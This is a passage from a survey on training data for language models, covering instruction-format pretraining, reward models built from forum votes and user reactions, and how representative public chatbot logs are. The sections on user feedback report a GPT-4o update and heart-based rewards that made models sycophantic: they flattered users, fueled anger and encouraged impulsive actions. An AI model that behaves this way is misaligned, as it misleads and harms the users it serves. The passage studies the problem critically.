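The gains on MixEval are large, but the advantage in open-ended answers shrank as models grew. Against models of the same size trained on the original pages, FineInstructions models won 65.1% of comparisons at 300 million parameters and 59.0% at 7 billion. On MT-Bench-101, a test of realistic requests scored out of 10, the largest FineInstructions model scored 4.3 and the largest one trained on the original pages scored 4.4.

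### Knowledge or practice at answering?

The paper mentions no instruction tuning for the models trained on the original pages. Patel and colleagues put the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:" around the test questions and had these base models continue the text. The FineInstructions models had seen this layout throughout training. A hand check of a sample of responses found that all the models answered reasonably well, with few degenerate outputs. But a readable response can still lose points because the model has had no practice at answering. Hewitt and colleagues brought untuned models close to normally tuned ones by training them on LIMA's answers alone, so even a little fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap considerably.

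Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons may look mismatched in format. They reply that the competing conversion methods also turn pages into requests and responses, so any gains over those methods must come from their own method's design. This is a reasonable defense of those comparisons, although some of the competing data pairs questions with a page and the tests usually don't. The defense does not apply to the comparisons with models trained on the original pages, which show the rises from 17.8 to 31.7 and from 24.0 to 33.0.

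The results for individual tests suggest that practice explains much of the gain on the larger collection. TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, makes up a third of MixEval, but its score rose only from 20.4 to 20.9. MMLU and DROP account for nearly two-thirds of the overall gain. MMLU also tests knowledge, but the ordinary model scored 28.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing among four options, so the format may have lowered its score. DROP includes the passage needed to answer each question. On the smaller collection, the TriviaQA score rose from 3.2 to 13.2, so the conversion may help models learn facts when there are fewer pages to learn from.

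Results at different model sizes suggest the same thing. Among FineInstructions models trained on the larger collection, the 300-million-parameter model scored 31.9 on MixEval and the 1.8-billion-parameter model scored 33.0. A model six times as large should store many more facts, yet the score hardly changed. A direct test would be to apply the same instruction tuning to both kinds of model before comparing them, as Cheng and colleagues did.

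### Real queries, but not their original mix

The requests in FineInstructions come from real people, but matching them to web pages changes the share that comes from each source. Stack Exchange's share falls from about half of the queries to no more than 1% of the final instructions, while the share from GooAQ, a collection of search-engine questions, rises from about a seventh to half. The two main chatbot logs together account for roughly 15%.

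The method can use a request only if some page answers it. Thousands of pages answer a search question such as "What effects does diabetes have?", but almost none answer a request to fix the user's own code. A model classified only 6.4% of the instructions as asking for a task to be done, such as writing a critique, and 0.25% as concerning code. By contrast, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up most of the customers' prompts that Ouyang and colleagues studied. FineInstructions may therefore prepare a model better for answering questions than for much of what people ask chatbots to do.

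The method also depends on earlier instruction data. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, wrote the examples used to train the small models to make templates and answers. Filtering the data with the final judge helped in some cases. On AlpacaEval, the model trained on filtered data won 61.4% of comparisons against one trained on unfiltered data for the larger collection, but only 46.5% for the smaller one.

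### Training without raw text

Two models from 2026 were trained on instruction data in place of ordinary pretraining, although little of that data came directly from web pages. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion unique tokens of prompts and answers, with some repetition. Training took 46 hours on 16 processors and cost about $1,500. Unusually, the model runs the same layers several times before predicting each token.

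Most of the available data came from FLAN and similar collections of academic tasks, and another large part was Wikipedia knowledge rewritten as questions and answers. Questions extracted from the web made up only about 0.2% of the tokens before sampling. The team labeled examples of web text with uneven formatting as "noisy" so that users could ask for a cleaner style. Li and colleagues had used a similar label to separate web answers from assistant-style ones.

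HRM-Text scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 60.7% on MMLU, compared with 75.5% and 65.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. But its training data were unusually close to the tests. FLAN includes training questions from several of them, including DROP and BoolQ, and one of the mathematics datasets was derived from GSM8K and MATH. Wang and colleagues checked for copied test questions and found a possible benefit only on DROP, where the score was still 81.1% on questions without overlap. That check doesn't account for the advantage of training on the same kind of question.

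Their experiments also show that results depend heavily on the training method. With the same data and amount of computation, an ordinary 1-billion-parameter model scored 48.4% on GSM8K when it learned to predict both prompts and answers, and 69.8% when only the answers counted in the loss. Letting each prompt token attend to later prompt tokens raised the score to 75.1%, and the new design raised it to 84.5%. Every version learned from instruction pairs, so the experiment doesn't compare instruction pairs with raw text.

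In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) used the same design for an English and Danish model with 1.78 billion parameters. They wanted to train only on data whose use was clearly permitted, which ruled out parts of the HRM-Text collection. They trained the first version on 161 datasets with 70.5 billion tokens in total, going through the data about six times. For the second version, they continued training on 103 billion tokens.

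About 4 billion of the original 70.5 billion tokens came from openly licensed documents that the team had turned into exercises. The model repairs damaged text, fills in missing words, continues a passage or puts paragraphs back in order. The correct answer is always the original text, so a program or judge can check responses against it without inventing facts. The exercises give the model human writing to learn from, but few users would make such requests.

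For other data, the team used Gemma 4 31B, an existing chat model, to write and check examples. The team also audited about a million conversations from a popular instruction dataset, keeping 46% unchanged, repairing 46% and discarding the rest.

| Model | English average | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 66.1 | 58.7 | 84.8 | 0.0 |
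| Mimir, second version | 77.8 | 67.4 | 91.7 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | 77.1 | 79.5 | 95.5 | 87.8 |

Mimir narrowly beat a model five times its size on the English average but was 12 points behind on MMLU. HRM-Text scored zero on programming, which shows that a narrow mix of tasks can leave out an ability entirely. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that Mimir's factual knowledge is limited and that it may do worse than conventionally pretrained models on subjects its data barely cover. They also say they did not isolate the effect of the instruction format. Web text still contributed indirectly, because the models that wrote and repaired much of the data were trained on it.

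## Can forum votes and user reactions replace paid comparisons?

Forum votes and user reactions can supply far more judgements than paid workers, but so far they work better as a supplement than as a replacement. Training on millions of votes makes a reward model better at spotting errors and irrelevant answers, but not at predicting which of two chatbot answers people will like. Reactions to a chatbot's own answers are closer to what developers want to know, but few users react, and rewarding their reactions can encourage flattery and discourage justified refusals.

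### From forum thread to preference pair

A forum thread often has several replies to one question, and readers vote on them. Developers use the question as the prompt and two replies with different scores as the chosen and rejected answers.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mathematics forum. A user asked whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on all real numbers. A reply with 16 votes said "Not in general" and gave a counterexample. A reply with 6 votes began "Yes, it's possible" and then stated the condition required. Both replies are mathematically sound, but voters favored the more direct one.

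The rules for turning votes into pairs vary. Wang and colleagues subtract downvotes from upvotes, add one if the person who asked accepted the reply, and form a pair from any two replies with different totals. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the reply.

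A reply with 14 upvotes scores 4 and a reply with 4 upvotes scores 2, so they make a pair. A reply with 3 upvotes also scores 2, so this rule doesn't pair it with the 4-upvote reply, while the first rule does.

Votes also depend on timing. If two equally good comments each get two votes an hour, the one posted five hours earlier will stay ten votes ahead. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset has 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit boards on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the dataset includes a pair only if the later comment has the higher score. A head start therefore can't explain the higher score, but the rule also discards pairs in which the earlier comment scored higher because it was better.

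The rule doesn't control for humor, since a joke can win votes whenever it is posted. The LIMA team picked its Reddit posts by hand because of this problem. Most voters also didn't ask the question and may never try the advice, yet the WorldPM scoring gives the asker's acceptance no more weight than one stranger's vote.

Wang and colleagues found that the vote margin between two answers made little consistent difference, although a narrow lead might seem less reliable than a wide one. On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, training pairs one or two votes apart gave an accuracy of 79.9%, compared with 84% to 86% for wider margins. On RM-Bench, a similar test, the closest pairs gave the best result. *VPO* (2024) uses the number of votes, not just which answer got more, to set how strongly a model should prefer the chosen answer.

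### Preference model pre-training

Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a reward model on forum votes before fine-tuning it on a small set of human comparisons. This extra stage, which they called preference model pre-training, came after ordinary pretraining and used 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia pairs came from edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text treated as the better version.

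The team then fine-tuned the models on much smaller datasets of summaries, common sense and ethical judgements. With 500 pairs, models with more than about a billion parameters were significantly more accurate if they had gone through the extra stage, but smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but by less. The forum data therefore reduced the need for human comparisons mainly when the model was large and few comparisons were available.

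Turning rankings into good-or-bad labels made the extra stage more useful. Take the mathematics pair above, with A as the reply with 16 votes and B as the reply with 6. A ranked comparison trains the model to give A a higher score than B. The team replaced it with two comparisons:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A".
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

Each comparison now has the same text on both sides. If a score is the sum of one number for the text and another for how well the label fits, the number for the text cancels out. The model learns which label fits each text, but training never directly teaches it to score A's text above B's.

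Using labels instead of forum rankings helps when the next dataset ranks answers differently, because a model trained on the rankings may have to unlearn them before it can learn what makes a good summary. On average, the labels raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The team tested this explanation by training models on symbols in one arbitrary order and then in another. The more the two orders differed, the more slowly the models learned. Labels worked better than a very different ranking but worse than a similar one, so a developer whose forum rankings closely match the target may get better results by keeping them.

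A model trained only to compare replies transferred poorly, and with enough fine-tuning data it did worse than a model that skipped the extra stage. The team therefore also trained the model to reproduce the better text in each pair. They suspected that comparisons alone taught it superficial cues, such as length.

Forum pairs also differ from later data in who wrote the answers. When Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a model, training on the pairs transferred better to two tests. This may be because both tests included model-written text.

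### Which forum's votes work best

In 2025, Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tested how well a model could learn to judge answers from votes alone. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the better answer, so guessing would score about 50. The last column uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

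| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | 83.3 | 75.0 | 62.9 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| ArmoRM, an existing reward model | 89.8 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) described forum data as less useful for modeling general preferences. The Reddit results fit that description, but the reward model trained on Stack Exchange data came close to a conventional one and was slightly better at predicting Arena votes.

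Votes from the mathematics board worked about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, even though the tests also cover chat, programming and safety. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that human preferences transfer across subjects is too broad, because votes from Reddit and Quora transferred less well. A narrower reading is that Stack Exchange voters favor careful, relevant answers whatever the subject, and such answers also score well on many of the tests.

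Keeping only the Quora pairs in which an existing reward model agreed with the voters raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4. The same filter raised the Stack Exchange score only from 84.4 to 84.9. Because the filter also relies on the reward model's judgement, the improved Quora result no longer comes from votes alone.

Wang and colleagues themselves advise against such filtering. They trained models on the pairs the filter rejected, and the model trained on the strongest disagreements scored 15.8% on RewardBench. Random errors would have left it near 50%, so they infer that these votes express real preferences rather than noise. They may be right, but a developer who wants a model to choose the answers labeled better in RewardBench still has good reason to remove those votes.

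### What 15 million votes teach

For the main experiment, the team trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test during training.

- Some tests contained deliberately flawed answers, such as ones with factual errors or ones that missed the question. The loss fell steadily for models of every size.
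- Others had answers that a program or an answer key could check, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some and got worse on harder ones, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
- The third kind recorded the preferences of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4. The loss soon stopped falling, and in some cases it rose.

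Wang and colleagues explain the third result partly by style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out forum pairs in which voters preferred the longer reply, but on only 57% of pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy on the first group then stayed about the same while its accuracy on the second kept rising, so the model relied less on length over time. If Arena visitors and GPT-4 favor long, heavily formatted answers, the model will agree with them less often as it loses this bias.

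To test this, the team calculated

adjusted difference = α × (difference in reward scores) + β × (difference in style),

where style covers length, lists, headings and bold text, and α and β are the weights that best fit the judges' choices. After this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three preference tests. But more training pairs still didn't help, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't know why.

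The trained annotators' judgements are a particular problem for this explanation. Adjusting for style barely changed the results on them, yet more data didn't improve the model there either. Stack Exchange votes may contain little further information about what these annotators value. Tone may be one example, since the tone of a good programming answer needn't suit someone who wants comfort or a story.

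Some of WorldPM's apparent failures are the judges' mistakes. In one Arena example, a visitor preferred a false proof about divisibility to a correct counterexample. WorldPM scored the false proof −1.84 and the counterexample 0.76, which corresponds to a 93% probability that the counterexample was better. A few such examples can't show how much of the missing improvement comes from bad labels.

### Votes as preparation for other data

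The forum pairs were still useful as a first stage of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three preference datasets, with and without WorldPM training beforehand. Trained annotators labeled HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, and RLHFlow is a larger open collection. The scores below are percentages, adjusted for style.

| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics, without WorldPM | Mathematics, with WorldPM | Arena votes, without WorldPM | Arena votes, with WorldPM |
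|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.9 | 77.2 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 79.4 | 83.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

With WorldPM's forum training, 7,000 pairs from trained annotators gave better results on both tests than 100,000 machine-labeled pairs without it. But 800,000 ordinary pairs without forum training did better than either. Forum training helped least with the largest dataset, as in Anthropic's earlier experiments, and results on safety tests were mixed.

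WorldPM also helped in Alibaba's RLHF process, where the company trained it further on in-house preference data. Scores on five internal tests rose by 1.1 to 7.9 points, with the largest gain in coding. For subjective qualities, Wang and colleagues recommend better annotation methods rather than more forum data.

### Learning from users' next messages

Chatbot users ask their own questions and see the model's own answers, so their reactions avoid two of the mismatches in forum data. But users rarely compare two answers. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a missing reaction is ambiguous, since a satisfied user may not bother to copy an answer. Some kinds of answer also draw more reactions than others, whatever their quality.

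In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for feedback in the messages people send after an answer. They had a language model classify a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, the public log described earlier. About 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

The team then sorted the follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction and dropped the neutral ones. The other four levels became grades for the previous answer:

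1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user engages with the answer, for instance by asking a relevant follow-up question.
4. The user expresses satisfaction.

Counting engagement as approval provides more positive examples, but it is a guess, since people also ask follow-up questions when an answer is incomplete. The team also changed some neutral cases to positive when a similar message nearby in the conversation was positive. They checked 20 examples of this pattern, and 90% supported the change. The final dataset has about 186,000 graded answers.

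Instead of comparing pairs, the reward model estimates the probability that an answer's grade y is above each level. Its score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is the model's expected grade, 2.6. These scores have a fixed scale, unlike Bradley-Terry scores, so developers can use them to compare answers to different prompts.

Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. The team had a language model look for such cases and corrected 572 grades, about 0.3% of the dataset. This small change raised the rate at which the smaller of the two reward models preferred a justified refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also lowered that model's accuracy on harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was the right choice, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

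The table compares the 8-billion-parameter WildReward model with the best score that any of eight conventional reward models achieved on each test.

| Test | WildReward | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| Choosing correct answers | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Arena votes | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward's largest lead is on the hard RM-Bench pairs, which test whether a reward model can ignore misleading style. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. The base model may also have contributed, because WildReward started from Qwen3, while many of the models it was compared with started from older Llama models. Training the same base model on ordinary preference pairs would separate the two effects.

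With the number of examples held constant, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many users did consistently better. The team also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote eight answers to each prompt as it trained, and the team ran DPO on the answers that WildReward scored highest and lowest. Llama's average over six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM scored the answers. With answers collected beforehand, WildReward raised the average only to 58.6.

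This method still needs a language model to interpret each message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) instead uses a form of self-distillation to learn from follow-up messages directly. Messages unrelated to the answer, such as a new arithmetic question, had almost no effect on training.

### Estimating how attentive each user is

Some chatbots occasionally show a user two answers and ask which is better. This produces ordinary preference pairs, but users have no particular reason to read both answers carefully. An employer can test paid workers with questions whose answers it knows, but a chatbot company can't easily test its users this way because they choose the questions.

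Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose having a stronger model write one answer and a weaker model the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model more often, while careless ones should choose each about half the time. They assume that

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 0.5 + η × (μ − 0.5).

Here μ is how often a perfectly attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user with η = 0.98 chooses the stronger model 73.5% of the time, and one with η = 0.2 chooses it 54.8% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, the first user would choose it about 37 times and the second about 27, a large enough difference to tell most such users apart. If the models are equally good, μ is 0.5 and every user is expected to choose each model half the time, regardless of attentiveness.

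The choices alone don't determine both a user's attentiveness and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless with μ = 1. In their main analysis, Cai and Li therefore assume μ is known and the same for every user. They suggest experts could estimate it from a few dozen comparisons. An algorithm then alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users.

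In their main experiments, they kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on those users' choices with DPO. Its win rate against the untrained model was 1 to 6 points higher than that of a model trained on all users' choices. When the two answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

The 400 users in these experiments were simulated. Their attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest were random, so the results show that the method can remove random errors. Real users also have different tastes. Someone who reads both answers carefully but prefers the weaker model's shorter ones would look careless, and the filter might remove their choices. If the stronger model also flatters users more, someone who always picks the more flattering answer would look attentive.

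### Training on hearts and thumbs

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested rewarding a chatbot for pleasing its users. At Meta, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on an answer. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot, so the team treated hearts as a sign of satisfaction. But hearts were most common in personal conversations and often came with a goodbye.

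The team combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested the resulting models on live users. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when hearts had a small weight in the combined reward, and 28% more when they had a larger weight. If the rate began at 0.1%, a 28% increase means about 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much weight on hearts could also make the model add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model sometimes penalized justified refusals.

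In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version was more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of sound judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began restoring the earlier version three days later.

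Besides adding the ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment, and neither statement reports an experiment that removed only the ratings.

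User feedback also made the problem harder to catch. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update based on the users' response. It later promised to add such a test and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

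*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how a reward can have this effect. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user, but 50% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training the model toward its highest-scoring answers will then increase flattery, even if nobody intended to reward it.

Most sycophancy may begin before preference training, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, measuring how often they abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions and affirmed users who asked for personal advice. After SFT, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

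These findings weaken the case for blaming human preferences in general, but they don't establish what happened with GPT-4o. The preference data for two of the three models, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, relied heavily on other language models, and the experiment didn't test adding live users' ratings to the reward.

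## Where do real users' prompts come from, and whom do they represent?

Developers with a popular chatbot can train on its users' prompts, while most others depend on public collections of conversations. The best-documented of these, WildChat, overrepresents programming, fiction and automated traffic, and underrepresents everyday questions and requests for advice. A company's own logs are closer to actual use, but they leave out people who refuse to let it train on their conversations.

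### InstructGPT's rules for choosing prompts

Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models by hand. Ouyang and colleagues applied five rules to these prompts. They gave reasons only for the last two, but the purpose of the others is fairly clear.

- Customers saw a recurring notice that OpenAI could train on their data, and the team took no prompts from customers' finished products. Those products would have brought in messages from people who had never seen the notice, such as shoppers writing to a store's chatbot.
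- The team removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts with the same long opening. Otherwise, a customer who pasted 5,000 reviews under the same instructions could have filled much of the dataset with a single task.
- Each user could contribute at most 200 prompts. Suppose one customer sends 50,000 prompts and 500 others send 100 each. Without the limit, the first customer supplies half of the data, and with it, 0.4%.
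- Each user's prompts stayed together in the training, validation or test data, to keep the tests fair.
- The team removed personal information from the training prompts, so that the model wouldn't learn one customer's details and perhaps repeat them to another.

The limit on prompts per user also changes whom the data represent. A sample taken without a limit reflects how often each kind of prompt occurs, while a strict limit brings users closer to equal weight.

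OpenAI couldn't get its first instruction prompts from users, because the original GPT-3 was a base model and users rarely sent it instructions. Someone who wanted a product description would do better to write its opening line than to ask for one. Labelers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were arbitrary tasks, which the team asked them to keep varied, and some combined an instruction with several worked examples. Others were based on the uses that applicants had described when they joined the waiting list for OpenAI's API, its service for software developers. OpenAI then trained an early model on labelers' answers and put it on the Playground, where customers sent it instructions. What users ask for depends on what they think a model can do, so prompts collected with an old model may be a poor guide to what people will ask a better one.

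### Public collections and their volunteers

Public collections depend on volunteers, whose reasons for taking part affect what they type.

- ShareGPT consists of ChatGPT conversations that users picked out and published through a browser extension, as Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bowling with ChatGPT*.
- Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered 142,808 conversations in 95 languages that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public.
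- LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, from as many as 210,000 IP addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026). The users were visitors to Chatbot Arena or to a demonstration of a model called Vicuna.
- WildChat's creators offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their conversations. The original version has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) counts 46% of them as English. The enlarged version has 4.7 million and runs to July 2025.
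- Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, has released about 140,000 comparisons from 2025 with their votes. The French government runs a similar site, *compar:IA* (2026), which has collected about 401,000 prompts, 89% of them in French. Science and education account for 32%, perhaps because many schools and universities use it.

Many of Arena's visitors come to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes LMSYS-Chat-1M as having shorter conversations, more edge cases and more ill-defined tasks than WildChat. In *Search Arena* (2025), where visitors compare models that can search the web, the average prompt is about a tenth as long as in WildChat.

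These habits help identify which collection a conversation came from. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to choose among seven collections using only the user's messages, without giveaways such as the placeholders that replace names. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. In a test with three collections, accuracy was 69% with the opening message alone and 73% with all the user's messages.

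The enlarged WildChat also contains a lot of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, searched for 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. They found 774 of these templates, which account for 39% of the 3.2 million conversations in the public release. The most common, used about 200,000 times, is an instruction to play a chatty member of a group for the game Blockman Go. Others are for sorting job advertisements or translating recipes.

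InstructGPT's rule about shared openings would have removed most of this repetition. A per-user limit might not have, because WildChat identifies users only by IP address, and the number of addresses rose sharply with the traffic. Most of the templates appeared after September 2024, too late for the version that Seegmiller and Preum used to measure shifts between users.

### How WildChat differs from actual use

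The most detailed public account of ordinary chatbot use is OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations on individual plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each. Users asked for information or advice in about 49% of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40%, and only expressed views or feelings in 11%. Nearly 80% of messages concerned practical guidance (such as tutoring or a workout plan), factual information or writing, while 4.2% concerned programming. The share related to work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later.

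In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) applied the same categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and compared the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures.

| Kind of use | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asks the model to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Asks for information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
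| Topic: writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect how Australians use chatbots, though they caution that the samples weren't designed for comparison. How WildChat recruited users seems a likelier cause, because work accounted for 41% of its conversations from the United Kingdom, 51% from the United States, 53% from Canada and 84% from China, all above OpenAI's worldwide figure. Different definitions of work may also contribute, since Ma and colleagues describe academic activity as work, while OpenAI's classification was based on employment.

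Automated traffic may account for part of the figure for self-expression. Self-expression's share was generally below 10% through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues suggest that people found more personal uses for the chatbot as they got to know it. But the templates surged in the same period, and a classifier would probably label the Blockman Go prompts as chitchat. Conversations labeled as greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer), which would fit a script that sends one message at a time.

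Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, using the same classifier for both. They left out WildChat conversations from September 2024 onward to avoid most of the automated traffic. In the table, occasional users were active on 1 to 10 days and frequent users on at least 26.

| Subject | Copilot, occasional users | Copilot, frequent users | WildChat, occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
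| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 8.0% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Occasional WildChat users use the chatbot for creative writing six times as often as occasional Copilot users do, and for travel questions about a fifth as often. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat overrepresents "power" users, because its mix of subjects is closer to that of frequent Copilot users. That explains only part of the difference, since even frequent Copilot users do far less creative writing than WildChat users. Copilot has its own skew because it belongs to a search engine. Looking up simple facts made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the six-month study and 49% at the end.

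WildChat's conversations are also unusually short. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories, using the right of access in European data-protection law, and donate them for research. These conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in the enlarged WildChat. The donors all had at least 100 conversations, so a fairer comparison is with equally active WildChat users, whose conversations averaged 2.6 turns. WildChat therefore provides little training on long conversations.

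Karnam and colleagues argue that WildChat users may behave differently because they know others will see what they write. The donors had written most of their prompts before the study, so they had less reason to hold back. Health and finance were their most common subjects, at about 10% and 9%. But people with especially private histories may have declined to donate, so this sample could still understate sensitive use.

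### Changes in 2026 and missing kinds of use

ChatGPT users' requests have kept changing. Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which uses OpenAI's data for July 2024 to September 2026, reports that practical advice is now the most common type of request, at 28.1%, and that coding help has fallen to 4.6%. Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. These levels differ somewhat from those in the 2025 study, so the two sets of figures don't form a single trend. Requests to create, find or analyze images and other media had reached 7.8% of messages by the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

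Language is another source of mismatch. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. WildChat has plenty of text in other languages, but not necessarily the same ones. For example, the most common language after English in its Australian portion is Persian, at 11%. Researchers often discard the non-English text. Suh and Chang, like Seegmiller and Preum, kept only the English conversations.

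The low share of coding in ChatGPT use doesn't mean that developers can neglect coding. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. In *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), OpenAI adds that Codex is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT.

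Other companies also have different users. Chatterji and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study in which programming accounted for 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. They attribute the gap partly to differences in who uses each chatbot and partly to Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve a job. A more recent study of Claude, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), draws on 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, but it also leaves out agents, including Anthropic's own Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A developer who wants prompts for a coding agent therefore can't use these studies of chat to decide what mix of prompts to aim for.

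### Can a developer correct the skew?

A developer who knows the mix of prompts in actual use can give each prompt in a collection the weight

weight = share of its kind in actual use / share of its kind in the collection.

If the developer used the Australian figures as a rough guide, a request for practical guidance would get a weight of 28.8/14.7, or about 2, and a writing request would get a weight of 0.85. The developer could then sample each guidance request more than twice as often as each writing request.

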